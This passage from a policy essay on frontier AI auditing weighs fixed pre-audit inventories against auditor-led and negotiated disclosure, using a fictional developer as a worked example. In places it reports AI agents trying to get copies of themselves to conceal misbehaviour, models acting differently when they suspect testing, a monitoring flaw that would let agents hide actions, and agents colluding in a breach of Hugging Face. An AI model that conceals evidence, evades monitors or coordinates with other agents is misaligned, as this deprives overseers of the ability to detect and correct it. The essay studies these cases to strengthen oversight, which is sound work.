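|---|---|---|
| Released models | Name, version and release date of each | Is the version on sale the one the developer tested? |
| Internal models | Codename, parent model, date of first internal use, main tasks, permissions and approximate number of users | What can this model change without a person's approval? |
| Training runs | Each run above a set size in the past year, and any planned for the next six months, with dates, cluster, compute and resulting model | Which runs produced a model that is missing from the inventory? |
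| Clusters | Location, owner, number and type of chips, and main use | Do the listed runs account for the capacity? |
| Monitoring tools | Each tool, the models and clusters it covers, and the team that reads its alerts | Where could a model act without anyone seeing? |

The definition of an internal model greatly affects which models a developer must disclose. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively inside the company. Charnock and colleagues deliberately go by whether a model does privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. The second definition is better for a list because, under the first, a developer could omit a released chatbot that it also allows to rewrite its training code.

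The list also needs a rule for variants. One workable rule would require a separate entry for any variant with broader permissions or weaker safeguards than its parent, and only a count of the rest. The developer would then need a separate entry for a version that complies with any request, but not for each of forty minor experiments.

Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments active at one time and how long each had been running, but gave this a lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That ranking makes sense for a report about risk, but an auditor needs the count first. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether a statement about how the company monitors "our internal models" covers three models or thirty.

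Knowing when a developer first used each model internally would help even an outside evaluator who only measures capabilities. When METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to allow for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for some time before the release. A dated inventory would let an evaluator use the actual dates instead.

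The entries on training runs and clusters come mostly from Belfield, who also asks for each cluster's main energy source. The list for a safety and security audit can omit the energy source, which is meant for estimating emissions. It can also replace Belfield's descriptions of training data and expected capabilities with pointers to the relevant records, because the auditor will examine those subjects anyway.

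The case for listing monitoring tools comes from the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, but warned that later models might learn to evade it, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to internal systems. Unless an auditor knows where monitoring was running, an absence of incidents is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

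### Records

| Item | What the developer names | What the auditor can then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Each log store, the activities it covers, its owner and its earliest entry | Who can search these logs, and who can alter them? |
| Evaluation results | Each test, the model version, the date, the evaluator and the storage location, including unpublished and abandoned tests | Which results did the system card leave out? |
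| Incident files | The number of files by model and severity, with their location and owner, including near misses | What did the near misses have in common? |
| Decision records | The minutes, approvals and written objections for each major decision, by date | Did the decision come before or after the test results? |
| Outside suppliers | Each company that holds relevant records, what it holds and any contractual limits on access | Does the auditor need the supplier's consent? |
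| Retention periods | How long the developer keeps each kind of record, and whether deletion is automatic | What will disappear before the audit ends? |

Kolt and colleagues suggest that incident records include near misses, meaning harms that could have happened but didn't, and cover who was involved, what caused the incident and how the developer responded. An initial list need only give the number of these records and where they are kept. The auditor can then choose a sample instead of accepting a few that the company thinks are most instructive.

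Retention periods take almost no effort to disclose. They are also the most urgent item on the list, as the dispute over ChatGPT's logs suggests, because they lose more of their value than any other item if disclosed late.

The list also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and the same is true of the list. Charnock and colleagues would require a new report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that frequent changes might lead companies to rush their reports. Updating a list of pointers should take less work, since adding a model means filling in one row.

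### What the disclosures would cost developers

Belfield accepts that training dates and compute figures could help competitors guess release plans and costs. Information about training data might give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Naming the cluster used for a particular run could make it a target for cyberattacks, although Belfield thinks the largest clusters are becoming hard to hide.

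Charnock and colleagues add that rivals might speed up their own work if they saw a developer shifting compute towards internal research. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Evidence of weak safeguards or poor governance would also embarrass the developer and could attract a regulator's attention.

Both papers broadly recommend publishing a general summary and sharing sensitive details only with trusted recipients. A pre-audit list needs no public version, so the harm from competitors and newspapers reading it should be small. The list could still leak, and the main security objection from those who prefer negotiated disclosure is that putting all these facts in one document may not be safe. Kwon and Casper point out that protecting such information requires secure facilities, expert staff and agreed procedures, which take time and money to set up.

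Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality cannot remove the risk that the recipient will find a company's practices inadequate. But finding inadequate practices is a large part of an audit's purpose, so this risk is a weak reason to narrow the list.

### An example

Suppose a fictional developer called Northmere sells two models, Mere 3 and the cheaper Mere 3 Lite, and uses a third, Osprey, only internally. It has three clusters. It gives its auditor the list on 5 April, two weeks before the audit begins on 19 April.

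| Item | Northmere's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision-makers | A release committee approves releases; the head of research alone approves internal use |
| Safety and security leads | Head of evaluations, in post since 30 March; head of security, in post for three years |
| People able to halt a release | The head of evaluations, for released models only; the chief executive can overrule; never used |
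| Recent leavers | The previous head of evaluations left on 16 March; free to speak to the auditor |
| Released models | Mere 3, 10 November; Mere 3 Lite, 2 March |
| Internal models | Osprey, in use since 23 March by 140 researchers; can write and merge training code |
| Training runs | On cluster C: Osprey, 5 January to 20 March, 4 × 10²⁵ operations; Mere 3 Lite, 8 January to 12 February, 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
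| Clusters | A and B, rented, mostly for serving customers; C, owned, 20,000 chips, for training |
| Monitoring tools | One tool, covering A and B |
| Logs | A central store for A and B; job logs for C on the cluster itself |
| Evaluation results | 31 tests of Mere 3, 30 of Mere 3 Lite, 9 of Osprey; latest Osprey test 13 March |
| Incident files | Mere 3, 11; Mere 3 Lite, 2; Osprey, none |
| Decision records | Committee minutes for both releases; a chat message approving Osprey's internal use |
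| Outside suppliers | A cloud company holds the access records for A and B |
| Retention periods | Central store, one year; job logs for C, 90 days, then automatic deletion |

The auditor acts first on the last row, the deletion schedule. On the afternoon of 5 April, it asks Northmere to suspend deletion. The oldest surviving job logs for cluster C date from 5 January, the day Osprey's training began. If the auditor had learned about the schedule only when the audit started, the first two weeks of those logs would already have been deleted.

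The auditor then compares the dates and finds that Osprey's latest listed test took place a week before its training ended, so either nobody tested the finished model or Northmere left something off the list. The head of research approved internal use on 23 March, when Northmere had no head of evaluations. The auditor therefore spends Monday going over the chat message with the head of research and asking what evidence supported the approval. On Tuesday it interviews the former head of evaluations and then the new one. On Wednesday it matches Osprey's nine tests to particular versions of the model and asks for any later results.

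Thursday is for cluster C. Suppose each of its 20,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Over the 90 days to 5 April, the cluster could have performed:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The two listed runs used 4.5 × 10²⁵, which leaves about 1.7 × 10²⁵, or a little over a quarter of the capacity, unaccounted for. The explanation may be ordinary, such as idle time, failed jobs or many experiments below the reporting threshold, but it could also be an unlisted model. The auditor can find out from the job logs, which still exist because it asked for them in time.

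By Friday the auditor can turn to Osprey's empty incident file. Osprey can merge code that runs on cluster C, where Northmere has no monitoring tool, so the auditor asks how anyone would have noticed an incident there. The auditor has not yet spent an hour on Mere 3 or Mere 3 Lite. Without the list, it would probably have started with those two models, because they were the only ones it would have known about.

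The entries can also be checked against one another. If Northmere had left out Osprey and its training run, the list would have left more than nine-tenths of cluster C's capacity unexplained. To hide the model, a company would also have to omit the cluster or give false figures for it, and the auditor could not detect either from the list alone.

### Whether the list would become a form

Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and a fixed list could clearly become one. Pro forma disclosure was common in the lawsuits that RAND studied, and a developer's compliance staff could likewise learn to complete the list while disclosing little.

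The list's usefulness depends largely on how the drafters word its items. One of the four questions that Charnock and colleagues would put first is what safety mitigations a developer has for its internal models. A company could answer truthfully with a paragraph that would fit any of its competitors. Boilerplate is harder to write when an item requires a name, a date or a file location. Even if Northmere's employee was bored when typing "a chat message", the auditor still learned something important from the answer.

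Standard questions have already been somewhat useful to evaluators. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. This is encouraging, but reassuring answers that nobody verifies can raise an auditor's confidence even if they are false. A signature would help, as it does under Rule 26, and so would checking a few entries at random in every audit.

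Even a good list will miss things its drafters did not foresee. Someone writing one before AI agents were common might not have thought to ask which models can merge training code. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat their proposals as a maximum rather than a minimum. So a fixed list is justified only if the auditor can ask for more after receiving it and someone revises the items regularly. Brundage and colleagues want a similar combination for audits as a whole, with a standard process and auditors who can choose their methods and adjust the scope.

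The objection is hardest to answer for companies that keep few records. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish information about governance could discourade developers from examining their own practices too closely. A confidential list reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. A developer that never investigates incidents can truthfully report that it has no incident files, and its list will look tidier than a more careful rival's. The rule could require developers to explain every "none" by stating who looked, where and when. Northmere would then have had to write that nobody was monitoring cluster C.

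## The case for letting the auditor decide what to ask for

An auditor checking a developer's safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, needs their design, their training data and the results of attempts to bypass them. Most of that would be useless in an audit of incident response, where the auditor would want the response team's instructions, the logs of past incidents and interviews with the team. Gomez and colleagues include both audits in a sample plan for a frontier developer, with 100 days for the classifiers and 80 for incident response.

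Those who favour auditor-led requests argue that nobody can write a good list of disclosures before knowing the scope of the audit. A list long enough for every audit would make developers collect information that most auditors would never use, and a short one would miss what matters at a particular company. The auditor knows the purpose of the audit and has often examined other companies, so it should decide what to request. Financial auditors have worked roughly this way for decades.

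### Engagement terms and request lists

A company and its financial auditor agree on terms before the work begins. International Standard on Auditing 210, which auditors in many countries follow, requires them to record those terms in an engagement letter or similar agreement. Management must agree to give the auditor access to all information it is aware of that is relevant to preparing the financial statements. It must also agree to provide any further information the auditor requests for the audit, and unrestricted access to the people from whom the auditor decides it needs evidence. If management refuses, the auditor must normally turn the work down.

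The duties to answer requests and make staff available let the auditor choose what to ask for. The duty to give access to all relevant information that management knows of arguably goes further, because it applies even if the auditor doesn't name the right record. So even the profession that relies most on the auditor's judgement doesn't rely on requests alone. This duty resembles the English duty to disclose known adverse documents, except that it also covers harmless records.

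The work then has two main phases. In planning, the auditor learns how the company operates, decides where serious errors are most likely and chooses what to test. In fieldwork, it examines records, interviews staff and tests samples. Before fieldwork, the auditor usually sends a request list, which accountants often call a PBC ("provided by client") list. An AI auditor's list might include the approval record for a particular release, the test results that the approver saw and an hour with the head of evaluations. The auditor can be that specific only if it learned during planning that the approval exists and who gave it.

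Gomez and colleagues describe how an internal audit department would plan its work at a frontier developer. The auditors study the company's strategy and policies, rank its risks, and build an "audit universe", an inventory of every process, team and system they could examine. To build it, they trace how each harm could come about. For a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing a model, they would follow the steps from the model's capabilities to the attack and mark each point where a safeguard should stop it. Those points include tests for cyber capabilities, classifiers, monitoring after release, incident response and the release decision. The auditors then pick the most important points and request records about them.

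This method ties each request to a possible harm, which is hard to do in a list written for every company. But internal auditors can spend months building their inventory from inside the company. An outside auditor with a few weeks would have to get most of it from the developer, and the result would look a lot like the systems section of a fixed list.

### What an auditor needs for planning

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information an outsider might use into four kinds. The paper is about reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework, but the division suits audits generally.

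| Kind of information | What it covers | Examples | Confidentiality | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management | Public to medium | Doesn't show whether staff follow the policies |
| Procedural | How the company puts its policies into effect | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Low to medium | Misses unwritten habits |
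| Operational | What staff do in practice | Staff interviews, message threads, following a task from start to finish | Low to high | Takes a lot of staff time |
| Technical | The models and the infrastructure around them | Test results, system logs, model weights | Mostly high | Risks leaks, and needs specialists and compute |

Homewood and colleagues would match the kinds of information a reviewer sees to the depth of the review. A minimal review would use only structural information. A more ambitious one would add procedural information and staff interviews, and a comprehensive one would use all four kinds.

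Reviewers can sometimes reach a useful conclusion without technical access. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. The tests examined whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of capability. METR read about the test methods and recommended changes without running the model or inspecting its weights. Requiring that every reviewer receive the weights would have added nothing to that review.

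Gomez and colleagues mark structural and procedural information as essential for planning. An organisation chart shows which team is responsible for a risk, and a process document shows which safeguard that team is supposed to operate. Gomez and colleagues call structural information the clearest case for unrestricted access, since auditors can't plan properly without it and it reveals little that an attacker could use.

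Their more detailed account of planning requires more than this. The auditors draw on all four kinds of information to build the inventory, and rely mainly on operational information, such as past incidents and near misses, to rank the risks. This seems more realistic, because an auditor who planned from policies alone would concentrate on risks the company had already thought of.

Auditors' information needs therefore vary less during planning than during fieldwork. Almost any auditor of a frontier developer would want the organisation chart, an inventory of systems and some idea of what has gone wrong before. The argument against a fixed list is much stronger for message threads, logs and model weights, which one auditor may need and another may not.

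### Four assurance levels

The information an auditor needs also depends on how confident the auditor is meant to be in its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, for limited assurance, to AAL-4, for very high assurance. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level and typical length | What the auditor draws on | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
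|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, an organisation chart, a list of key staff, signed statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems and training runs; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2: months | Partial access to the models' workings, samples of training logs, compute records, incident and decision records, interviews across departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results; breaches of policy in the areas examined | Undisclosed systems and training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
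| AAL-3: several years | Full access to all models, detailed compute accounts, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

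Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if someone soon invested heavily in the technology.

The levels support the auditor-led view, because collecting enough material for AAL-3 would be wasteful when the client has commissioned three weeks of AAL-1. But an auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2, the only levels the authors considered feasible before 2027, cannot detect an undisclosed system. Even at AAL-1, the authors include an organisation chart and a list of key staff in the standard package rather than relying on the auditor to think of asking for them.

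The same paper contains a catalogue of 37 kinds of access in six groups:

- the model itself, from sending queries to retraining it
- information about the system, such as logs and compute records
- governance records, such as minutes and approvals
- interviews and direct observation
- feedback from users and outside researchers
- public material

An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed would ask for a version with few safeguards. To check whether the release committee followed its own rules, the auditor would ask for minutes, approvals and interviews. The catalogue would therefore be very useful to someone drafting a request list. The organisation charts, model lineage and compute records it lists would show part of what a company has, but it doesn't list an index of where the company keeps everything.

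Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms instead of individually negotiated ones. The contract would state what the auditor may examine, how it may use the information and when its access can grow or shrink. If the company thinks a request is excessive, an independent mediator would settle the dispute quickly. The auditor could still adjust the scope, since a company may meet the agreed terms while the serious risks fall just outside them.

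### Evidence that the useful access depends on the task

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, and that any further access should depend on the hypothesis being tested. Under their statistical approach, once someone chooses a starting presumption and an acceptable error rate, the auditor can calculate how much evidence it needs.

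Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with fewer than 1% of requests for dangerous instructions, and the auditor presumes that the true rate is at least 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* independent requests would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The auditor could therefore reject the presumption at the 5% level after 299 requests without a dangerous answer. For a claim of 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995. If the auditor instead presumed that the claim was true, it would have to find enough dangerous answers to disprove it, and a small sample would favour the developer. Cen and Alur compare the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in law.

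An auditor cannot settle every claim with queries alone, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment that an evaluator limited to queries could not have run. Researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about possibly being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

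Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators who study deception to see the model's raw reasoning and its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It also wants outside evaluators to have as much access as the developer's own evaluators. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation for a living, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the experiment is still good evidence that some risks call for deeper access than others. However, to demand equal access, outside evaluators first have to learn from the developer what access its own evaluators had.

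In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments measuring how the useful mix of resources changes with the task. They varied how far an auditor could see into a model, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how much compute it could use. A small neural network, called a probe, stood in for the auditor, and its size represented compute. They ran each combination with 64 different random seeds and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where they found some, an auditor could make up for having less of one resource by using more of another.

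| Task | Models examined | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting when a developer reports a model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Adds about 0.19 to the score in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
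| Detecting lies by a language model | Four language models with 24–72 billion parameters | First visible internal layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15, and an estimate of 0.10 has an error of 0.05. The auditor can calculate both averages from the classifier's predictions alone, so extra predictions help more than access to its internals.

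The score in the other two tasks is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the manipulation task, a probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 however much data and compute it had. It improved when it also had access to the numerical score behind the prediction and the layers inside the model.

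In the lie-detection task, more data made up for some of the missing access, but not all. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, slightly worse than the 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. It rose to 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model but 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so an access rule based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

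These results are a good argument against giving every auditor the same technical access, which would be much more than a fairness auditor needs and might be too little for an auditor looking for manipulated responses. But they also give reason to doubt how well an auditor can choose in advance. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. Extra data usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and so did deeper access for one kind of lie. An auditor that collects evidence for the problem it expects may therefore be poorly prepared for a different one.

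Goyal and colleagues did not test what an auditor gains from knowing who works on what or where the records are. They name documentation, logs and audit length as resources that could be studied in the same way. In every run, the researchers had already chosen which model to probe, so the experiments concern how deeply to examine a known model and give no evidence about whether a developer should first disclose which models it has. Researchers could test that directly by planting problems in the records of a simulated company, giving only half of the auditors a list of its systems, and comparing how many problems each half found.

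### Systems the auditor has not heard of

Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer with an internal model called Osprey, had given its auditor no list. The auditor is doing an AAL-1 audit of the public model Mere 3, and receives the organisation chart, the names of key staff and signed statements about how Northmere trained Mere 3. Nothing in this material gives the auditor a reason to ask about Osprey, and it could truthfully report that it found no serious problem with Mere 3.

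Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness. The auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system, and readers take the result as a verdict on the whole company. The paper also describes related mistakes, such as approving a system whose settings later change, or safe components that become unsafe in combination. An auditor who can choose its own questions may well avoid the related mistakes by asking about a system's settings and connections, but only if it knows the system exists, and it doesn't know about Osprey.

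Every auditor should ask open questions, such as which other models an interviewee's team uses, because doing so takes almost no effort. However, Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or want to protect the company's value. An engineer who is unsure whether Osprey is within the scope of the audit can easily decide that it isn't and leave it out.

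The engagement terms might fill the gap, since management would have promised access to all relevant information it knows of. That promise works better in finance because financial statements cover the whole company, so few transactions are irrelevant. In an audit of Mere 3, Northmere could argue with some justification that information about Osprey is irrelevant because it is a different product. The promise would be more useful if the contract made the whole company the subject of the audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

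An auditor could also look for unexplained computing power, as Northmere's auditor did with cluster C. But Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take compute claims largely on trust.

Request lists also work in finance because the auditor already knows what records a company should have. Companies keep a general ledger, a central record of their transactions, and an auditor can ask for it before learning anything else about the business. AI developers have no equivalent record that must list every model and training run. Until they do, an auditor who relies on requests will start out knowing less than a financial auditor. The auditor-led approach therefore seems right for detailed evidence but inadequate for finding out which systems exist.

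### Phased disclosure

A compromise is to require every developer to disclose a small set of facts, and more detail when those facts suggest a problem. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes something similar for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants. Cofone and Strandburg think regulators should not take a company's reasons for secrecy at face value, because secrecy can also hide choices that benefit the company and harm the public.

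Under their scheme, a company would first disclose facts that reveal no trade secrets and don't help applicants cheat, such as how often the system makes mistakes and for which groups. If the mistakes fell much more heavily on one group, the law would presume that the company must disclose more. The company could rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. Otherwise it would have to disclose more, perhaps only to a limited audience.

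Cofone and Strandburg did not design this for audits of frontier developers, but the same steps could work there.

| Fact that every developer discloses | Warning sign | What the auditor could then require |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in use, with dates of training, testing and first use | The last safety test came before the end of training | Full test records and the evidence behind the approval |
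| Each cluster and large training run | The listed runs leave much of the capacity unexplained | Job logs for the cluster |
| The number of incident files for each model | A heavily used model has none | Records of what the monitoring covers, and interviews with the model's users |
| The people who approve releases, and recent leavers | A safety lead left shortly before a release | An interview with the former lead and the messages about the release |

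The developer would keep its most sensitive material private until the auditor had a specific reason to see it, and would also have a chance to explain. If Northmere could show that cluster C had stood idle for three weeks because of a cooling fault, the auditor might not need all the job logs. If Northmere refused to provide either an explanation or the logs, the auditor could report the refusal or draw an adverse inference from it.

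The scheme depends heavily on the initial facts. A lender's error rates can provide a warning because someone can compare the system's decisions about many people with what happened later. A model that only Northmere's researchers use produces no such record. Unless the mandatory base includes internal models, phased disclosure would leave the auditor with the same blind spot as ordinary requests.

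Developers would also learn which answers lead to more questions. A company could run a quick test after training to avoid the first warning sign, or classify incidents as routine faults. Some of these responses would be improvements, since a late test is better than none. Random checks of a few entries could catch some of the others, and would also help keep developers honest under a fixed list.

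The staged process is also slow. In a three-week audit, a ten-day dispute over whether a warning sign is serious enough would take about half the time. Brundage and colleagues' rapid mediation would help, but developers should also have to suspend routine deletion of records as soon as they disclose the initial facts, so that the records still exist when the dispute ends.

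## The case for negotiated and limited disclosure

Developers generally prefer to settle an auditor's access by contract, which sets out what the auditor may see, where it may work and what it may publish. A developer that considers the terms unsafe can refuse to sign. No major developer seems to have argued publicly against a compulsory list of its staff, clusters and record stores, probably because nobody has formally proposed one. But developers have explained why they want control over sensitive information, and their reasons also apply to such a list.

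Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

Developers can also argue that fixed rules would come too early. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) pointed out that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Legislators who wrote a list of required disclosures now might put the wrong one into law before anyone had learned what evaluators need.

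### What a thief could learn from the list

The entries that most helped the auditor of Northmere, the fictional developer, would also help a thief. Anyone trying to steal the weights of its internal model, Osprey, would know to start with cluster C, where the monitoring tool would raise no alert, and could guess when Northmere would delete the job logs. The list also shows that the head of evaluations had been in the post for less than a week, which could help someone impersonate a colleague.

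Spies can already find some of this, for example in the public profiles of senior staff. But piecing it together takes work and leaves gaps, whereas the list would be up to date and certified by the company. Every auditor or agency with a copy would also become a target, and a small non-profit is unlikely to be as secure as a frontier developer.

OpenAI's internal monitoring is one subject that calls for secrecy. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine it between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had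 since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. Publishing the full report before the fixes could have greatly helped an attacker.

However, the reviewers needed the internal code and documents, so the example is a good argument for keeping sensitive facts from the public but not for keeping them from an auditor. The security objection applies most strongly to making many copies of a list, and much less to letting one vetted auditor read it.

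### Trade secrets and flexible contracts

A company can't take back what a competitor has learned. If a rival found out how much compute Northmere had used to train Osprey, a confidentiality agreement would let Northmere sue over the leak, but the rival would still know the figure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators.

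This is a reasonable worry, because few organisations can do the work and some of them deal with several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave the non-profit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

The same exercise is also good evidence for negotiation, since it was a voluntary pilot and still gave METR, an outsider, access to internal models. But METR presumably had to rely on each company to identify its most capable model.

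Contracts can change quickly too. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, about a month after promising embedded evaluation. By comparison, the audit law that Illinois passed in 2026 will not require audits until 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

The developer and auditor can also adapt their contract to the audit. Goyal and colleagues think their results leave room to negotiate, so a developer that refuses to reveal a model's internal layers could offer more queries instead. But no number of queries would make up for an undisclosed model.

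### The White House accord and the embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same on 12 September. Six days later Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

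On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess it, and an independent board committee should oversee the reports.

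The accord is voluntary. It creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't set qualifications for auditors, specify testing methods or require publication of the results. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring an auditor and telling it very little.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, sees this flexibility as an advantage. Companies can choose specialist auditors without waiting for the government to license them, and can adjust their controls as the technology changes. The institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks such a public promise. But it also notes that nobody has defined "robust" controls, and that a new developer that has not signed the accord might face no consequence for ignoring it.

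More precise promises would be easier to enforce. The commission could fairly easily show that a company had broken a promise to give its auditor an inventory of internal models, but it would struggle to show that a company had failed to "partner" with an evaluator.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had still been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

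Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. But in the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

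The companies' position has some merit for pre-audit disclosure. A developer that controls publication has less to fear from telling an auditor about an embarrassing model, so keeping information from the public may make the developer franker with the auditor. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the amount of compute used for an unreleased model would interest both competitors and anyone trying to judge the model's risks.

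More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A workable arrangement would keep the initial list confidential but let the auditor publish how many entries the developer had withheld and how those omissions limited the audit.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

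The best-documented example of negotiated access is the investigation that followed the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted about $400,000 of free use of its models for their analysis. The version published by Redwood Research contains the full list of questions and exclusions.

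| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits: 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August |
| Period examined | 26 June to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI |
| The seven questions | Which models took part; their instructions; the sequence of key actions; their reasoning; any concealment; any collaboration; whether the test itself contributed |
| Outside the scope | Similar incidents; whether the agents would have done worse things; how the behaviour arose in training; the safeguards; the extent of the breach; OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |
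| Models | No queries to the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
| Records | No direct access to OpenAI's systems, but the investigators could request datasets |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Publication | The investigators could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

Six of the questions resembled ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier article. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test. The exclusions mattered at least as much as the questions. The investigators could study what the agents did, but not how well OpenAI had trained them or responded.

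The investigators' experience with the records bears most directly on pre-audit disclosure. During their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI said it had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in their second report that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. It had found these through a simple search for agents that had used the agents' main message channel.

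The investigators then tested the new data themselves by taking a random sample of 100 messages and trying to find the transcript that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test required a separate record of the messages to compare with the transcripts.

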